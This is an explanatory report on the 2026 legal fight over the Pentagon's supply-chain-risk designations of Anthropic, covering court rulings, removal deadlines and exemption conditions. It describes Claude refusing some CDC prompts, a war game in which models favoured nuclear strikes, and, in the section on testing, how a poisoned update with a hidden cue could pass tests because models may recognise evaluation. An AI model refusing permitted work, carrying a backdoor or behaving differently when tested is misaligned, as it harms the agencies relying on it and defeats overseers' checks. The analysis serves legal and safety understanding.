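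Henderson relied on a common rule of interpretation, that a word in a list takes some of its meaning from the words around it. For example, a rule against "forging, tampering with or otherwise changing a signature" would not apply to someone who signs differently after getting married. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that it similarly means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which she read as concerned with "nefarious actors". In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

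There are reasonable textual arguments on both sides. In favour of the majority, Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it replaced "adversary" with "any person". But "any person" describes who can pose a risk, not what that person must do. A bribed employee or a criminal with no link to any foreign power can tamper with a chip, so Congress had a good reason to drop "adversary" even if it still had tampering in mind. And if "manipulate" simply means "control", it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage and malicious functions separately, since both are ways of controlling a product.

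Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats. The complaint is fair, but judges disagree about how much such statements should count, and Frazier acknowledged that the statements cannot settle a case alone. The statute's list of verbs is probably better evidence for Henderson, because Congress voted on it.

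She also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA similarly argued on the industry's behalf that a law against foreign espionage could now be used to coerce companies in ordinary contract talks.

### Harder cases

It is easier to judge how broad each reading is by considering a supplier other than Anthropic. Suppose a company sells the Army mapping software and announces that it will end support in a year. Lin and Henderson would presumably see an ordinary business decision. Under the majority's definitions, the company has not really denied the Army anything if old copies keep running without updates. But if the program depends on a server that the company plans to switch off, the definitions fit fairly well, because the statute expressly includes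 a product's maintenance and retirement. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, which would be difficult if the company was already leaving.

A supplier might also refuse to provide one feature. For example, a drone maker might not be willing to write software that lets its drone fire without a human operator's approval. Since the drone never had that function, it would be a stretch to say that the maker is denying it. The majority's definition would apply much more naturally if the maker had built the function and then locked it.

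This distinction is hard to apply to language models. A model learns general skills from its training data, and further training teaches it to refuse some uses of those skills, so a refusal can look like either a missing feature or a locked one. Katsas treated Claude's refusals as something Anthropic does to the model, which puts them closer to the locked drone. A contract clause with no matching restriction in the model would be a harder case, because the supplier would not control how the product worked and could only sue over a breach or withhold the next version.

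The majority's reading might cover even an ordinary software licence. Many programs limit the number of users and lock out anyone beyond it. The maker controls the program so as to deny its use, and the customer agreed to this when it bought the licence. No sensible official would call that a threat to national security. But if the definition covers almost every supplier, the required findings are almost the only limit on the power. They ought to prevent an exclusion in a case like this, but the official who wants the exclusion makes them, and the majority reviewed them with considerable deference.

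If an engineer, out of conscience, secretly trained a model to give slightly wrong answers about bombing targets, the engineer's motives might be as good as Anthropic's, but the act would be deceptive and would corrupt a military system. All three judges in Washington would surely call this a supply chain risk. Lin would too, if she accepted that the engineer was an "adversary". Under Henderson's test, judges would therefore have to decide whether someone hid what they were doing from the customer, rather than whether their motives were good. Concealment is usually easier to establish.

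### How both rulings can stand

The two courts judged the same company and largely the same events but reviewed different decisions. A week after Lin's ruling, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the two findings were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin had no power to review the section 4713 finding.

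The results are also compatible, because a supplier can fall outside a narrow definition and inside a broad one. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252. He could consistently accept that Anthropic was not an adversary and was not plotting sabotage, because he read section 4713 as not requiring either.

The disagreement over less intrusive measures is harder to explain by differences between the two laws, because both require almost the same finding. The judges disagreed partly because they had different risks in mind. The Pentagon can test each new version of Claude for a secretly poisoned update before using it, and Lin faulted the government for not explaining why that would be inadequate. Testing may also reveal whether Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse some tasks, but it will not remove the refusals.

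The Pentagon lost its power under section 3252 but kept its other, broader power, which can support nearly everything section 3252 would have allowed.

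## Could Anthropic have altered or disabled Claude?

Anthropic had no way to switch off or change a copy of Claude already running on the Pentagon's secure systems, according to evidence that the government did not dispute in California. But the company could change a new version before delivering it. In his memo, Michael warned of both dangers, but within weeks the government's case in California relied only on the danger from new versions.

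### Michael's argument

Michael's four-page memo of March 2 was the only analysis behind the designation. The Pentagon's file also held a vendor's background report on Anthropic, dated February 26, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described. His argument has four steps:

1. AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Because they are opaque, the military might not notice a change that the supplier had made.
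2. Anthropic controls what goes into Claude. It can "alter system guardrails and model weights", in words that Bot Mutiny quoted from the D.C. Circuit's summary of his reasons. Claude might also "degrade as new data is introduced", which Michael called drift.
3. Anthropic had become hostile during the negotiations, so the military could no longer trust it.
4. Anthropic might therefore "disable its technology" or change Claude's behaviour, even in the middle of an operation, if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines.

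The conclusion requires Anthropic to have both the means and a reason to interfere. On the means, Michael wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor in ordinary software is a concealed way into a system, but in a language model the word usually refers to a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Lin found that nothing in the Pentagon's file explained, even in outline, how Anthropic could access or disable a running model.

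### What happens to a model after delivery

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Developers set these numbers through training, then save them as files that can run on other computers. Answering a question uses the weights but does not change them.

When customers use Claude through Anthropic's own online service, Anthropic runs the computers and can close an account or replace the model overnight, so Michael's warning would make sense there. For the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic only provides the model, and the Pentagon or a main contractor puts it into operation.

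The main technical evidence in California was a declaration describing this arrangement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. As Lin summarised it, Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after deployment, or see the military's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block or change an answer. The commercial version has stronger safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene.

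In its brief in Washington, Anthropic said that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to disable a model.

Fixed weights also address most of Michael's worry about drift. A deployed Claude does not learn from new data, so new data cannot degrade it. It may still become less useful, because a model trained before a war began has no information about that war unless someone supplies it. Its behaviour can also change if a contractor rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to different tools. But Anthropic doesn't control any of this, and the military would face the same problems with a competitor's model.

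According to Ramasamy, Anthropic has to train a new model to update Claude, and the new model completely replaces the old one. Suppliers of ordinary software can often repair a program with a small patch instead. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results from models. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

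Lin concluded that Michael's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", and that the company could easily have corrected it if the Pentagon had asked. Government lawyers complained that Anthropic should have sent Ramasamy's declaration to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Lin replied that the company learned the grounds for the designation only after it sued.

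Anthropic acknowledged in its brief that it could influence the military's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". That rules out a kill switch, but Anthropic trains every new version and could alter one before it was deployed, and the military would eventually want a newer version.

### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

On March 17, two weeks after the designation, Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter "or even shut off" the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration. Lin noted that its section on Anthropic's access to Claude dealt only with the risk from updates. In later filings, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning" in a future version.

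Lin saw this change as a sign that the Pentagon had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. That is a little harsh, because Michael did not invent the update theory for the lawsuit; his memo had already mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that could introduce vulnerabilities. Lawyers also often narrow a case when the other side's evidence defeats part of it, and it would have been worse to keep defending a claim they could not support.

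But the change badly weakened the Pentagon's claim to urgency. The military has good reason to act before warning a supplier that can shut down a model during a battle, whereas it can avoid a danger in a future version by waiting to install it. Lin noted that the Pentagon controls when it deploys new models and held that concerns about them could not excuse its failure to hear from Anthropic first. Michael also said the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", but the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

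In Washington, the government did not entirely drop the idea that Anthropic could interfere after delivery. The appeals judges had asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once deployed. Anthropic's April 22 brief describes a new declaration in which Michael listed ways the company could "continue to affect the functioning of its models" after handing them over. He referred to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company answered that these engineers could reach a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

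An Anthropic engineer working inside a secure system might be able to damage it, which is an exception to the claim that Anthropic has no access. But the military takes the same risk with any contractor's staff, and it can end the risk by withdrawing their access. The engineer's access also doesn't let Anthropic's executives disable Claude from San Francisco.

### Could testing find a planted fault?

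To sabotage an operation through an update, Anthropic would have to train a model that passed the Pentagon's tests but failed later. For example, it might train Claude to summarise intelligence reports accurately but leave out an important detail when a report mentioned a certain type of weapon.

The company would also have to choose the cue long in advance. It cannot see the military's prompts or send a signal to a deployed model, so it could not decide to interfere after learning of an operation it objected to. The fault would appear whenever the cue did, including in operations that Anthropic had no objection to. A poisoned update would therefore give Anthropic much less control than Michael described, though it could still do great harm.

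Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that testing can find some planted behaviour in a large model, but no known method can prove that there is none. In experiments, researchers have trained models to behave normally until a chosen phrase or situation appears, and ordinary test questions often miss the behaviour because they do not include the cue. Investigators tend to do better when they can also examine the training data or the model's internal activity, or when they already have some idea what to look for. Capable models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

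Michael was therefore right that a hidden change could be hard to detect. Lin found only that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of the Pentagon's tests, not that those tests would catch every fault. With better evidence, the Pentagon could have made a respectable case that testing alone was not enough.

But that case would apply to every AI developer, and Lin's main answer to the poisoning theory was that many software suppliers could attempt the same thing. Language models are arguably harder to inspect than ordinary software, because an expert can read a program's source code line by line but cannot read a model's weights that way. This difference justifies more caution about AI models in general, but it gives no reason to trust a competitor's model over Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

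A promise in a contract would not remove the risk either. Government lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its "moral and policy judgments", whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. By the same reasoning, a competitor could agree to any lawful use and still secretly tamper with its model. The Pentagon would need another reason to trust one company more than another, and the reason it gave in California was that Anthropic had become hostile.

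### "Trapped in amber"

The D.C. Circuit took the danger from new versions more seriously. Judge Katsas answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version. The Pentagon, he wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. The military can safely keep running an old copy of Claude indefinitely, but the copy will fall further behind newer models, including those available to other countries.

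This is a good reply to the argument that fixed weights solve the problem. Hegseth's January strategy strengthened that reply by calling for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A military that replaces its models so often depends heavily on whoever trains them. The policy also leaves little time for testing that might reveal a fault, a risk the Pentagon chose to accept.

Falling behind might be expensive, but commanders would have time to plan around it, unlike the loss of a system in the middle of a battle. If Anthropic delivered a new Claude that refused important work, the Pentagon could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier. It could also run the two versions side by side to see what had changed.

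Katsas was also concerned about changes beyond secret sabotage. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Under the majority's reading of section 4713, training Claude to refuse a task is manipulation even if Anthropic does it openly.

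On that reading, Anthropic almost certainly had the means, because training models is its business. According to CCIA, Judge Henderson objected that the majority had found "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article" whenever a supplier is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The majority could therefore rule for the Pentagon without deciding whether Anthropic would ever have poisoned a model, so the ruling is little evidence on that question.

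### The refusals at the CDC

The government cited two incidents as evidence that Anthropic might interfere with Claude's work. One was the refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

Lin attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and found no sign that the agency suspected carelessness or malice. Anthropic told the Pentagon during the negotiations that the problem was "now almost resolved".

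The incident supports part of the Pentagon's case. A developer can obstruct a government agency's legitimate work by setting general safety limits, even with no hostile purpose. The agency also needed outside help to fix the problem, which might take too long for a military unit in combat.

The incident is weak evidence of possible sabotage, though. The agency could see that Claude was refusing, whereas a saboteur would want the model to appear to work. Anthropic also helped remove the obstacle once it knew about it. The obvious remedy was to use a version designed for government work, which the Pentagon already had.

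### The question about Venezuela

The other incident was the question about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael wrote in his memo that "Anthropic leadership questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, although the company's existing terms clearly permitted that use. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that this made him seriously doubt whether Anthropic would leave its software running.

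Michael's declaration of March 17 described the questioning more modestly, as a comment that one unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a company supplying the Pentagon with software. The Pentagon's file does not show what the executive's concern was, and Lin noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use.

The D.C. Circuit had somewhat more evidence to consider. Anthropic itself had put news reports into the record that, according to Bot Mutiny, said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic, which has denied raising such concerns, suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

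If the executive did object, the incident is more troubling than the dispute over the two restrictions. The Pentagon knew about those restrictions and could plan around them. An objection to a use the contract permitted would suggest that Anthropic might resist other permitted operations, and the Pentagon could not easily predict which ones. This is probably the best reason in Michael's memo for doubting Anthropic as a long-term supplier.

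Asking how a customer used a product is still very different from sabotaging it. A supplier might ask to learn whether the product worked, or to check that the customer had followed the contract. If Ramasamy's account is correct, even an executive who strongly disapproved of the raid could not have made Claude stop working during it. Anthropic could have refused to supply the next version, or trained it differently, in which case the Pentagon would have had to decide whether to install it.

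## The 180-day deadline and the exemptions

The Pentagon set three successive dates for ending its use of Claude. On February 27 Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would go on serving the military for "no more than six months". Davies allowed 180 days in the removal memo of March 6, and then another 180 in a nearly identical memo stamped April 2. Breaking Defense, which obtained the April memo, gave the resulting deadlines, and the arithmetic is easy to check:

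| Order | Start | Count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | Six calendar months | August 27 |
| The removal memo | March 6 | 25 days left in March + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 2 in September = 180 | September 2 |
| The April memo | April 2 | 28 days left in April + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 29 in September = 180 | September 29 |

Davies allowed 180 days, almost the same as Hegseth's six months, which came to 181. Her first deadline fell six days after his only because she started counting a week later. The April memo extended the deadline by 27 days, the time between the two memos, to September 29, which was 33 days past Hegseth's limit. Hegseth had written "This decision is final", but there is no sign that he objected to the extra time. The official website for reporting compliance also gave September 29, so units and contractors worked to that date.

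### The April memo

Between the two memos, Judge Lin blocked the designation that the first one carried out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on March 26, suspended Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the lawsuit continued. It also barred the Pentagon from "issuing or maintaining any guidance" to staff or contractors that put either into effect.

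The March memo looked like this kind of guidance. But Lin did not order the military to keep using Claude. She said the Pentagon could still take any lawful step that had been open to it before the February 27 posts, such as switching to other AI providers.

Lin delayed the injunction by seven days, so it took effect on April 2 (Kilpatrick Townsend's client note, *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026)). The government appealed the same day but never asked for an emergency stay, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Davies's second memo is also dated April 2.

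Breaking Defense found one key difference from the March text: Davies no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

Davies probably reissued the order to comply with the injunction, keeping the removal but dropping the reason that Lin had suspended. Breaking Defense did not make this connection, but the government came close to making it in a report that Lin had demanded by April 6 on the steps taken to obey her. The government told her that the Pentagon had issued a memorandum to its senior leaders on April 2, and that it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). MLex did not describe the memorandum's contents. Its date and readership suggest that it was probably Davies's second memo, but it could have been a separate notice about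 the injunction, like those other agencies sent to their staff.

Nobody has publicly explained the later deadline. Davies may not have meant to grant more time. She set the period as 180 days from the date of the memorandum, so reissuing the text with a new date would have restarted the count.

Dropping the phrase probably solved the problem for the Pentagon's own computers, but the ban on contractors' use of Claude still needed a designation to support it. The Pentagon had one left, under section 4713. Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) warned contractors that the injunction did not cover that designation and that they still had some duties under it. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation.

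Davies could therefore probably have kept calling Anthropic a supply chain risk if she had cited only section 4713. Leaving the label out was safer because both designations used it, and a commander reading the memo could not have told which one she was enforcing.

The change was slow to reach suppliers. General Atomics' April notice still used the old description. It also gave a 180-day limit without a start date, so suppliers could not tell from it whether the deadline was September 2 or September 29. No news outlet reported the later date until Breaking Defense did that summer.

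### How the order reached contractors

The 180-day deadline applied to the whole Pentagon, and each level of command used some of that time before passing the order on. The Air Force issued its own order on May 21, nearly eleven weeks after the March memo. Breaking Defense reported the gap as a month and a half from Davies's "initial memo", but that interval matches the April memo. The Air Force gave no reason for the delay in its order, which referred only to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO".

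Seven weeks later, on July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors. The laboratory develops technology for the service, much of it through outside companies. It asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove them by September 1, four weeks before the Pentagon's own deadline. For a contractor that first heard of the order on July 9, the 180 days divided like this:

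| Period | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 to May 21 | The Air Force had yet to issue its order | 49 |
| May 21 to July 9 | The laboratory had yet to send its notice | 49 |
| July 9 to August 1 | Contractors searched their systems and reported | 23 |
| August 1 to September 1 | Contractors removed what they had found | 31 |
| September 1 to September 29 | The laboratory's reserve | 28 |

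The contractor got 54 days, less than a third of the total. The laboratory said it needed the reserve for "administrative processing time" and for any changes to contracts. That was reasonable, because a contractor might be late or might need new terms before it could deliver the work without Claude. But the reserve left less time for contractors, who had the most to do. Before a company could remove Claude, it had to find it in its software, including software bought from others, and it had just over three weeks to do so.

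Many contractors had more warning than this. The laboratory told companies that had already answered an earlier notification to ignore the July notice, and anyone who followed the news had known about the ban since March. But Davies had given contracting officers only 30 days to notify contractors. If she kept that limit in the April memo, it expired on May 2, nearly three weeks before the Air Force issued its own order, and a company first notified on July 9 was notified 68 days late.

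Waiting for the courts would have been risky. Lin struck down Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on August 27, the day his six months would have run out and five days before the laboratory's removal date. She also held that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in ordering an end to the use of Anthropic's products based on those two measures. But she again left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and the section 4713 designation still stood. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25, so a contractor that had held off hoping for a different result would have had four days to remove everything before the Pentagon-wide deadline.

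The removal continued in the meantime. Two weeks after Lin's ruling, Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of the work on its classified systems off Anthropic's models and would finish by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Anthropic had ended up in the California court by forum shopping, and he called the D.C. Circuit case "the more important one".

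### The conditions for an exemption

An exemption would let a unit keep using an Anthropic product after the deadline. According to Alper, Davies wrote that she could authorise one "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". The passage that CBS News quoted from the memo, together with its report that only Davies could approve a request, gives five conditions:

1. The activity is mission-critical.
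2. It directly supports national security operations.
3. No viable alternative exists.
4. The part of the Pentagon making the request submits a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.
5. Davies approves it.

Davies said only that she would consider requests from units that met the first four conditions, so those units had no right to an exemption. The April memo presumably kept the same terms, since Breaking Defense found only one important change.

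An activity can meet one of the first two conditions but not the other. Payroll is arguably mission-critical, because an army cannot function for long without paying its soldiers, but it supports operations only indirectly. Translating local news for troops on a mission directly supports an operation, but the mission could probably go ahead without it.

The third condition became harder to meet as the year went on. In March, CBS reported that Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, so almost any classified work that depended on a language model had no alternative. But nobody needed an exemption then, because units could lawfully use Claude until the deadline, and by September other companies' models had arrived. An alternative could also be somewhat slower or less accurate than Claude and still be viable.

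Under its risk plan, a unit could refuse new versions of Claude for the few months it took to find a replacement. This would largely avoid the danger the government emphasised in California, a poisoned update.

If such a plan could make Claude safe enough for the military's most critical work, it could presumably do the same for less critical work. Hegseth had found that no measure less intrusive than exclusion was reasonably available, but Davies was prepared to accept one in special cases. The best reply is that Davies's office might be able to supervise a handful of careful plans but not thousands. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument when it let Hegseth make a clean break. But that argument does little to show that each banned use was dangerous.

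The conditions are also hard to reconcile with Davies's instruction to remove Claude first from systems behind critical missions, because those systems were the most likely to qualify for an exemption. She may have wanted units to learn early which of them they could not replace.

The request had to come from a "Component", a part of the Pentagon such as a military service or agency, so a contractor apparently could not apply for itself and would have to persuade its military customer to apply. The official who decided the requests led an office that had helped recommend the designation. But having one official decide every request would make the decisions more consistent. It would also keep them inside the Pentagon, whereas Michael had complained that the military would have to ask Anthropic for exceptions to its usage policy.

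An exempted unit would presumably still be bound by that policy, because Davies could waive her deadline but not change Anthropic's contract terms. The unit would therefore keep using Claude under the two restrictions that Hegseth had refused to accept.

### A targeting tool

A targeting tool in active use would have had an excellent case for an exemption in the spring, because such work is clearly critical and clearly counts as direct support. During the war on Iran, a person familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that it sifted intelligence reports faster than an analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that the next strike could follow in under four hours. Montgomery was describing AI's contribution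 in general, so the figures do not measure what Claude alone added.

In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If the memo had demanded removal within 30 days, the operators would have needed an exemption immediately.

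By September they would have struggled to get an exemption. Michael told reporters that everything on the Maven Smart System had moved to other models "months ago". He said its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than both. Michael had written the case against Anthropic, so his account of users' preferences deserves some doubt. But if the replacements had been running for months in real operations, they were viable, even if Claude had been somewhat better.

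### A coding assistant

A programmer at a Pentagon supply agency who uses Claude to write code would almost certainly not qualify for an exemption, however much the work slowed down without it. The slowdown might be large. One official, who pays for Claude privately and spoke anonymously to Vincent, claimed to get as much done with it at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems.

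Most of the official's complaints, though, were about the GenAI.mil platform. It had no API for other programs to send requests to a model, and the official could not use it to build agents or work inside an email inbox. A competitor's model with those features might have closed much of the gap. The programmer could fairly object that a product the Pentagon has not connected to its systems is not an alternative. This is the best argument available, but Davies's wording leaves unclear whether such a product counts as one.

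That would not be enough to justify the request, because the programmer still has to meet the first two conditions. Few people would call an assistant that helps write code for tracking spare parts mission-critical. The case would be stronger if the programmer were repairing targeting software during a war. Even then, the assistant would support the operation only indirectly, through the software, and Davies asked for direct support.

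### A product with Claude buried inside

Software companies often build on one another's products, and Breaking Defense warned that the people using an application may not know that it relies on Anthropic. For example, an Air Force squadron might plan aircraft repairs with a contractor's software that includes a search function from a subcontractor. If that function sent each query to Claude, the squadron would still see only a search box.

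The squadron cannot seek an exemption until it learns that the subcontractor uses Claude. The subcontractor is two contracts away from anyone entitled to apply, so someone would have to pass that information up the chain. The squadron would also need the subcontractor's help to write a risk plan, since only the subcontractor knows which version of Claude it uses and what data it sends.

The squadron's exemption request fails if the subcontractor can put another company's model behind the search box in two weeks, because that would be a viable alternative. If the change means months of new security tests for the whole program, the squadron may have no working version on September 29, and its case becomes much stronger. It would still have to show that planning repairs directly supports operations, which is easier for a squadron at war than for one at home. Of the three examples, this one is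 the most likely to need an exemption at the deadline, because nobody may have noticed the problem in time to fix it.

In March, the lawyer Franklin Turner told Alper that Davies's exemption clause reflected how hard it would be for most vendors to certify that their entire supply chain was free of Anthropic, and that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". But difficulty in certifying is not one of the conditions for an exemption. A contractor that cannot trace every component of its software has not shown that the software is critical, or that nothing could replace Claude within it. The exemption is therefore much less useful to a company that is unsure whether it has Claude in its software than to a commander who knows where Claude is and cannot do without it.

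There was also little time to request an exemption. A contractor to the Air Force Research Laboratory that found a hidden copy on August 1 had 31 days until the laboratory's deadline and 59 until the Pentagon's. The request would presumably have had to go from the company to the laboratory, then through the Air Force to Davies. The laboratory's four-week reserve could have provided time for this, although the laboratory did not mention exemptions when it explained why it wanted the reserve.

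### Known requests

There seems to be no public record of any unit asking Davies for an exemption, or of her granting or refusing one. This is only weak evidence that nobody asked, because requests would be internal, some might be classified, and the April memo itself stayed out of the press for more than three months.

Officials' statements suggest that there were few exemptions or none. In the remarks Vincent reported, Michael said he expected the last tenth of the classified work to move on time and did not mention any exemptions for it. In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. If that was true of every unit, no exemption was in use by then, but such a general statement could easily leave out a small secret project.

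One possible candidate for an exemption is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. In April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the agency had begun deploying it around mid-April, about two weeks after Davies repeated her order to remove Anthropic's products. The agency did not strictly need an exemption before September 29, though installing a new Anthropic product seems inconsistent with removing the company's products "as soon as practical". To keep Mythos after that date, it would have needed approval from Davies or a decision from a superior of hers. Finding weaknesses in critical networks might well have met her conditions. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

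## Nuclear, missile-defence and cyber systems

Davies told officials to start the removal with systems "supporting critical missions". Alper, who saw the memo, gave nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence as examples, and CBS News also listed cyber warfare.

The published passages of the memo don't directly explain this order of priority, but the most likely reason is Davies's fear of catastrophic harm to troops. If a hidden fault in Claude is equally likely wherever the model runs, it makes sense to begin where the fault would do the most damage. An error in a report on an enemy missile launch could kill people, a greater harm than the money wasted by an error in a travel claim.

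Michael had a related fear, though his began with refusals. After the Venezuela raid, he wondered what would happen if Claude went down, or if "some refusal happened for the next fight", while troops were relying on it. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael told Hegseth about this worry, and that the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed that they depended on one supplier and had no alternative. Refusals are also most harmful in critical systems, so this fear, too, leads to removing Claude from those systems first.

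### Support software, command systems and the decision to fire

The list of critical systems is easy to misread. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Memo Sets 180-Day Countdown to Pull Anthropic AI From Military Systems* described the order as covering "nuclear command", but Alper described systems that support missions such as nuclear weapons. Most software that supports a nuclear mission has no part in commanding it. The examples below are illustrations, not known uses of Claude.

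| Mission | Supporting software | Command system | Decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Repair records for missile silos; summaries of reports on foreign missile tests | The sensors, links and codes that warn the president of an attack and carry orders to the forces | The president orders a launch |
| Missile defence | Simulations of how many interceptors a base needs | The radars and computers that track a missile and guide an interceptor | A commander, or a computer acting under a commander's authority, launches the interceptor |
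| Cyber warfare | Translations of an adversary's technical manuals; searches for flaws in code | The network from which operators control an intrusion | A commander approves the attack |

The public evidence concerns Claude's use in support work. According to TechInformed, Amodei listed its classified uses as intelligence analysis, operational planning, modelling and simulation, and cyber operations. These categories are broad, and he did not name any weapon or command network.

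The evidence is strongest for cyber warfare, because Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and Amodei said the military was using Claude in this field. The details of that use are not public. Claude might have explained an unfamiliar program to an analyst or written code for breaking into a network. Support is hard to separate from weapons in cyber warfare, since code that a model writes for an attack can become part of the weapon.

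The closest publicly known link between Claude and nuclear weapons is the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs warheads. Claude was available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). But Livermore also does much other science, and access to Claude doesn't show that anyone used it to work on warheads. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, so Davies had no authority over it.

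For missile defence, the public evidence is about what Anthropic was willing to allow. It does not show that Claude was in use.

There seems to be no public evidence that Claude ran inside a nuclear command network, guided an interceptor or made a decision to fire. This lack of evidence proves little about command systems, because the military would keep such details secret. Davies's list doesn't settle the question either, because an order to remove a product from every system can include systems that never contained it.

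The same caution applies to a letter that the Air Force sent to many of the largest military contractors in mid-July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the contractors had until September 1 to make sure all their software for weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic's products, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. The Air Force may have known of particular cases, or it may have wanted contractors to look for them.

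### Human control of nuclear weapons

In February 2026, a senior defence official said it remained Pentagon policy to keep "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that no policy to hand the decision to AI was under consideration. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a republished Washington Post report, also noted that Britain, France and China had made similar commitments.

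In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the annual defence law of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out such a decision.

The word "informing" matters because a model could influence a launch decision without making it. If a president had ten minutes to respond to a warning and an AI summary wrongly described a test flight as an attack, the president would still decide, but on false information. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, told the Post that having a person in the loop was not enough, and asked how far AI would affect that person's judgment.

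Dean was commenting on a war game at King's College London in which versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all quickly favoured nuclear strikes. The game is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real warning system, but it is a good reason to be careful about taking a model's advice. It doesn't justify removing only Claude, since the competing models did the same.

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their dispute over autonomy concerned non-nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on those is a directive last updated in 2023. In June 2026 Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

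### The nuclear agency's stop-work orders

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads, acted against Anthropic separately from the Pentagon. It told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The ruling says it also sent the company stop-work orders, which tell a contractor to halt work without ending the contract.

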